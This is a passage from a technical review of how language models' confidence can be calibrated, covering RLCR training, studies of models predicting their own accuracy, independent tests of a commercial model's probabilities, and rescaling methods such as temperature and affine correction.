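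Hard problems may be an exception. With confidence $q$, a right answer earns $2q$ more than a wrong one under RLCR, compared with 1 more under RLVR. When the model is 10% confident, the incentive to be right is a fifth as large. Standard GRPO fully restores this incentive only when all the responses in a group state the same confidence. The weaker incentive fits the results from Ma and colleagues, where RLCR lost accuracy only on AIME. It might also explain why Lee and Lee found a larger loss for Qwen2.5-7B than Damani and colleagues did with the same collection of training problems, since only Lee and Lee tested on AIME. However, RLCR had higher average accuracy than RLVR across the CalibSFT benchmarks, which include three years of AIME.

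The distilled Llama model is the only clear case of a serious loss in accuracy. RLCR lowered its accuracy by 7.4 points and removed only a sixth of its calibration error. RL-ARC reduced the loss to 2.8 points, so a different reward can recover some of the accuracy. Lee and Lee don't explain why this model lost so much more accuracy than the two Qwen models.

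## Does trained calibration carry over to new questions, and does it beat rescaling?

Trained calibration carries over only partly to new questions. Models trained to predict their own accuracy predict it well on questions close to their training data. On other topics, their confidence mostly reflects how strongly they favour one answer, so it stays high when they strongly favour a wrong one. Rescaling takes less compute than training, and it is usually the better way to correct the overall level of confidence when there are labelled examples of the questions the model will face. But training can sometimes separate right answers from wrong ones that have the same confidence, which rescaling can't do.

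### Calibration depends on the questions

*Key Concepts in AI Safety*, a guide from CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, describes a system as better calibrated when its probabilities are closer to the real proportions in the evaluation data. The same probabilities can be wrong for different data.

Suppose a spam filter is calibrated on 1,000 emails, half of them spam. It gives 100 of them a score of 0.7, and 70 of those are spam. These 70 are 14% of all the spam, and the other 30 are 6% of the legitimate emails. At a second company, only 100 of 1,000 emails are spam, but each kind of email looks the same as at the first. The filter now gives 0.7 to 14 spam emails and 54 legitimate ones, so only 14 of those 68 emails, or 21%, are spam.

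In general, if the share of positive cases changes from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ and nothing else does, a calibrated score $p$ should become $p'$, where

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p} \cdot \frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}$$

Here the odds fall from 0.7/0.3 = 2.33 to a ninth of that, 0.26, which is a probability of 0.21. On the logit scale, the correction subtracts ln 9, or about 2.2. Temperature scaling can't do this because it only divides the logit. The logit of 0.7 is positive and stays positive at any temperature, so the probability stays above 0.5.

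In multiple-choice questions, the right answer is usually about equally likely to be any letter, so a change in subject or difficulty is a more common problem than a change in how often each letter is correct. In early self-prediction experiments by Kadavath and colleagues, for example, a model trained on trivia was badly wrong about its own performance on story completion.

### What models learn when they predict their own accuracy

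Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition when trained to predict their own accuracy*, investigated why such training transfers poorly. They trained ten small open-weight models, including versions of Qwen, Llama and Mistral, to predict how well they would do on a multiple-choice question before answering it. The five datasets covered medicine, science and arithmetic, with separate four-option and ten-option versions for science and arithmetic. Within each dataset, the training and test questions came from different categories, so ophthalmology, for example, appeared only in a test set.

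The models answered without written reasoning, so Yax and colleagues could define a model's accuracy on one question as the probability it gave the correct option. They trained a small add-on and an extra output layer to predict this probability, using squared error as the loss. The add-on left the model unable to answer questions, so they took the answers from the original version and the confidence from the trained one.

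They then compared the trained confidence with accuracy and with what they call output consistency:

$$1 - \frac{H}{\ln M}$$

$H$ is the entropy of the model's probabilities over the $M$ options. Consistency is 0 when all options are equally likely and 1 when one option has all the probability. If a model assigns 0.97 to a wrong option and 0.01 to each of the other three, its consistency is 0.88 but its accuracy is 0.01.

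Before training, the confidence the models stated in words had almost no correlation with accuracy (0.04). After training, the correlation on the test questions was 0.73. Some of the improvement may come from reading confidence from an extra layer instead of asking the model to write a number.

On medical questions, the trained confidence of one model, Qwen3.5-9B, correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). It was far too high on many questions where the model reliably chose a wrong option. It also never fell below 25%, the accuracy of a random guess, although the model did worse than that on many questions. On arithmetic, the trained confidence correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84).

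The arithmetic test was much closer to the training data because its difficulty level lay between levels the model had trained on. To check whether this explained the difference, Yax and colleagues tested every model on all five datasets. Models trained on arithmetic tracked accuracy on arithmetic but consistency on science and medicine, while models trained on science or medicine tracked consistency on all five datasets.

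The same pattern appeared for individual questions. The further a question was from the most similar training questions, the closer the model's confidence was to its consistency rather than its accuracy. The correlation was 0.49, so distance explains about a quarter of the variation, and there is no sharp boundary between familiar and unfamiliar questions. Confidence also began to track consistency early in training and accuracy later. A developer who tests only on familiar questions could therefore keep training for gains that won't carry over to new ones.

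This can make confident mistakes hard to catch. A model that has thoroughly learned a falsehood may favour it as strongly as a truth, and it is then equally consistent in both cases. Yax and colleagues suggest that such errors may be undetectable from inside the model. Their experiments don't establish this, because the models judged each question before answering and without reasoning. A model that works through its answer, or looks it up, might catch some of these errors.

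The study also measured correlation rather than calibration, and confidence can correlate well with accuracy while being too high throughout. Still, the study raises doubts about how much training adds on distant topics, since anyone with access to the option probabilities can calculate consistency without training. The out-of-domain results for other methods don't resolve these doubts. CATTO's models were too inaccurate on new tasks for their lower ECE to mean much, and CalibSFT lowered ECE on general questions but made confidence worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

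### Jev, a commercial test

In September 2026, TypeSafe AI released Jev, a model that returns decisions and probabilities instead of text. According to TypeSafe AI's *Introduction*, a developer sends Jev data and a question. Jev can choose from a list of options, score the data on a scale, or give the probability that a statement is true. Jev is a good test of whether trained calibration carries over because customers use one fixed model on data of every kind.

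In *Introducing System One Models and Jev*, TypeSafe's founder, Almeida (2026), calls the training method "Reinforcement Learning for Calibrated Decisions" and writes that "all answers are accompanied with calibrated probabilities and confidence scores." The post defines "calibrated" as "higher confidence means higher accuracy", which is a much weaker property than calibration because it concerns only the ranking of answers. According to Rafe and Das (2026) in *Calibrated Decisions at Scale*, the company has published no calibration metrics, so its claim is weak evidence without outside tests.

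Molas (2026), in *Jev can't be calibrated*, argues that no fixed model could be calibrated for every customer. Jev returns the same probability to any two companies that send it the same email with the same prompt. If 70% of such emails are spam at one company and 21% at the other, that probability must be wrong for at least one of them.

This is correct when the answer depends on something the model doesn't receive, such as a customer's base rate, but not for every change in the data. The customer could include its base rate in the data it sends. And a model that always returned the true probability given its input would stay calibrated on any mixture of inputs, provided that probability were the same for every customer. But real models are at best calibrated on average over data like their training data, so a different mixture will usually make them miscalibrated. The argument rules out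 a general guarantee of calibration, but it doesn't show how large the errors are.

Molas also cites a case in which Jev, asked about a fair coin, gave heads a probability of 0.92. Customers' data can't explain this failure, because the right answer follows from the prompt.

### How large are Jev's errors?

In *Jev calibration, tested on 1,232 banking support messages*, Islam (2026) had Jev sort customers' messages into 77 categories. Jev was right on 79.5% of them, with an average confidence of 88.1% and an ECE of 8.6%. The ECE equals the difference between average confidence and accuracy, so Jev must have been overconfident at practically every confidence level. The problem was worst in the middle of the scale, where only 44% of the answers with a confidence between 0.6 and 0.7 were right. Jev gave 41% of its answers a confidence of 1.0, and 97.5% of those were right.

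A single temperature fitted to 50 labelled messages lowered the median ECE on other messages from 9.2% to 5.9%. With 400 labels, the median was only slightly lower, at 5.8%, which suggests that one temperature can't fix most of the remaining error.

Jev gave the right category a probability of exactly zero in 6.2% of messages. These messages account for about three in ten of its mistakes, and temperature scaling can't correct them because it leaves a probability of zero unchanged. Jev's confidences were still useful for deciding which messages needed human review. At a target of 95% precision, 58% to 60% of messages could skip it.

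This is decent evidence that Jev's probabilities can be quite inaccurate in ordinary use, but it covers only one dataset and one version of the model. Some of the apparent errors may be mistakes in the dataset's labels, since 77 categories of banking message are bound to overlap. The result also can't show whether TypeSafe's calibration training helped, because there is no version of Jev without that training to compare against.

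Rafe and Das found a different problem when they used Jev to extract facts from Texas police reports on car crashes, such as whether a driver had fallen asleep. They checked its probabilities against 2,416 human judgements. Jev's average probability was 4.8%, but only 2.7% of the statements were true. Its probabilities were also not extreme enough. The correction they fitted lowered a probability of 5% to about 0.4% and raised 90% to about 94%.

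Part of the excess comes from rounding. Jev returned only multiples of 0.01 and never returned zero on these yes-or-no questions. On average, it therefore has to overstate the probability of anything that happens in fewer than 1% of cases, however well TypeSafe trains the underlying model.

Rafe and Das then applied Platt scaling, which multiplies the logit by one fitted number and adds another. They fitted it on half of the reports, and it cut ECE on the other half from 2.3% to 0.7%. They also asked two frontier language models to state probabilities for the same reports. One was calibrated without any correction and the other wasn't. The language models had the advantage of more context and could reason before answering, but the comparison shows that a model sold on its calibration isn't necessarily better calibrated than a general one.

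Jev was overconfident on the banking messages and underconfident on the crash reports, so no single correction would fix both. The question format may also matter. Molas cites an experiment in which Jev was much better calibrated when answering yes-or-no questions than when choosing from a list, even though the underlying problem was the same.

### What rescaling can and can't change

Temperature scaling doesn't change the model's top answer to each question. It normally needs labelled questions, and it needs access to the model's probabilities, which some commercial services don't provide.

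Dey, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?*, work out how much any correction based on one confidence score can achieve. Let $P$ be the original confidence, $\tau(P)$ the corrected one and $q(P)$ the share of answers at $P$ that are right. The expected squared error is then

$$N + I + E\bigl[(\tau(P) - q(P))^2\bigr]$$

$N$ is the uncertainty that would remain even with all the available information about each answer. $I$ measures how much the chance of being right varies among answers with the same confidence. Rescaling affects only the last term.

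Suppose a model gives every answer a confidence of 0.9. It is right 80% of the time, and all its mistakes come from confusing minutes with hours. Lowering the confidence to 0.8 brings ECE to zero but reduces the squared error only from 0.17 to 0.16. The remaining 0.16 is all $I$. Rescaling can't remove it because every answer would still get the same confidence, but a predictor that recognised questions about units of time could.

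Corrections that preserve the order of the scores also can't fix scores that are in the wrong order. If a model is right on 80% of the answers it scores at 0.7 but only 60% of an equal number it scores at 0.8, the best such correction gives both groups 0.7. That matches their average accuracy but hides the fact that the first group is more accurate.

Training can reduce $I$ because it can assign different confidences to answers that previously had the same confidence. Plain SFT reduced $I$ in the Amazon experiments, and ConfTuner reduced it for Ministral but much less for Llama. When only the overall level of confidence is wrong, training has no such advantage over rescaling, and in the later test of CFT, temperature scaling gave clearly better calibration on all four models.

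### Adding a shift for each class

A slightly richer correction can change the top answer. An affine correction multiplies each class's log probability by one number and adds a separate constant for each class:

$$\ln p'_k = a \ln p_k + b_k + \text{constant}$$

The final constant makes the probabilities sum to 1. If all the $b_k$ are equal, the rescaling is temperature scaling with $T = 1/a$. If they differ, the rescaling can also correct a model that favours certain classes, or adapt it to new base rates. In the spam example, correcting the probability from 0.7 to 0.21 changes the filter's decision from spam to legitimate.

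Estienne, Vera and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting Language Models to Produce Good Class Probabilities for Classification Tasks*, compared these methods using small amounts of labelled data, on tasks such as sorting news articles and recognising what a user wants. They judged the probabilities by log loss instead of ECE. Temperature scaling often improved only slightly on the models' original probabilities. The affine correction did significantly better and sometimes came close to SFT.

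SFT greatly improved the models' decisions, but overfitting made their probabilities worse than they could have been. SFT followed by an affine correction gave the best results on both counts. However, fitting the correction on the same examples as SFT gave no improvement over SFT alone, presumably because the model already fits those examples too well for its overconfidence to show. Setting some examples aside for the correction avoids this problem but leaves fewer for SFT, and it also gave worse results than Estienne and colleagues' three-stage procedure.

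Estimating the shifts doesn't always require labelled examples. In earlier work, the same group estimated them from the classes' base rates alone, which is useful for a company that knows roughly how much of its email is spam but hasn't labelled any.

### Borrowing confidence from the pretrained model

*Your Pre-trained LLM Is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) fits a temperature without labels. The method relies on the pretrained model being better calibrated than the fine-tuned one. It runs both models on the same questions, keeps the questions on which they give the same answer, and chooses the temperature that brings the fine-tuned model's probabilities closest to the pretrained model's.

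Questions on which the pretrained and fine-tuned models disagree would push the temperature too high. Suppose the pretrained model gives answer A a probability of 0.5 and answer B 0.3, while the fine-tuned model chooses B with 0.95 confidence. The pretrained model's 0.3 is a poor estimate of whether B is right, because fine-tuning may have taught the model something. If B is right in 60% of such cases, lowering the fine-tuned model's confidence to 0.3 would make it badly underconfident.

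The two models probably disagree more often on hard questions, so fitting the temperature without the disagreements may leave the fine-tuned model too confident on those questions. Agreement between the models is also some evidence that an answer is right, so the pretrained model's confidence may be too low on the questions that remain. These errors may partly cancel, but checking that requires labels. The method also can't help where the pretrained model is itself miscalibrated, as pretrained models often are when the prompt leaves the answer format unclear.

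### Borrowing confidence from a probe

Dey and colleagues describe another method that needs no labels for the new questions. They train a probe, a separate predictor of whether an answer is right, on labelled questions from elsewhere. The probe can use information that the original confidence leaves out, such as the network's internal activations. They run it on unlabelled examples of the new questions and fit a correction that maps each original confidence to the probe's average prediction at that confidence. After that they need only the correction, so the probe can be slow and use a lot of compute.

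The probe doesn't have to be right about individual answers. In the example with minutes and hours, a probe that predicted 0.8 for every answer would lead to the best possible correction, even though it wouldn't identify any mistakes. But if the probe's predictions are too high by 0.1 at every confidence, the corrected confidences will also be too high by 0.1, and more unlabelled questions won't reduce that error.

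This is a serious limitation if probes behave like those Yax and colleagues trained. Far from their training data, those probes gave high confidence to consistent answers, including wrong ones. If a model makes more confident mistakes on a new subject than on the old one, the probe would therefore overestimate the model's accuracy on the new subject, where a developer without labels most needs the probe.

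### Testing a repair and auditing what remains

Because of this risk, Dey and colleagues recommend using some labelled questions to decide whether to adopt a repair. Their test works like a series of bets that the repair lowers squared error. The stake starts at 1, grows after each question where the repaired confidence does better and shrinks after each one where it does worse. The developer adopts the repair only if the stake reaches 20. If the repair doesn't lower squared error, the stake can't grow on average, so the chance of adopting it is at most 5%.

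In 47,400 trials on different splits of the data, this test accepted a repair that lowered error on held-out questions 43% of the time, compared with 15% for a more conventional test.

The last step is an audit for errors that remain after the repair. In the example with minutes and hours, confidence is 0.8 everywhere and the errors average zero. But the model is always wrong on the questions where it confuses the units, so its confidence there is too high by 0.8. The audit tests whether errors correlate with features such as a question's topic, and it can find patterns only in the features that the developer gives it. It counts several answers to the same question as one piece of evidence, since they often share a mistake.

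Dey and colleagues also found that a lower squared error doesn't always lead to better decisions about which answers to review. A correction can bring every confidence score closer to the truth without changing which answers a reviewer sees first.

### When to train and when to rescale

Rescaling is the obvious first choice for a developer who has labelled examples of the questions the model will face. Fifty labels were enough to fit a temperature for the banking messages, though a correction with a shift for each class needs more. Temperature scaling suits a model that is generally overconfident, while an affine correction suits one that favours certain answers or is used where base rates have changed. Without labels, the pretrained model is a reasonable source of confidence if its weights are available and it is known to be calibrated on similar questions. A probe makes more sense when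 there are many labels from a closely related task.

Training is worthwhile when right and wrong answers have similar confidences, because rescaling does not fix that. It is also the natural choice for a chatbot that states its confidence in words, since the chatbot covers too many subjects to correct each one separately. Its training questions should be as varied as the ones users will ask. Rescaling on held-out questions is still useful after training, as the combination of SFT and affine correction shows.

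With either approach, some labelled questions should come from actual use and be replaced as that use changes. A correction fitted when half of a company's email was spam will be wrong once spam falls to a tenth, even if the model is unchanged and both spam and legitimate emails look the same as before.
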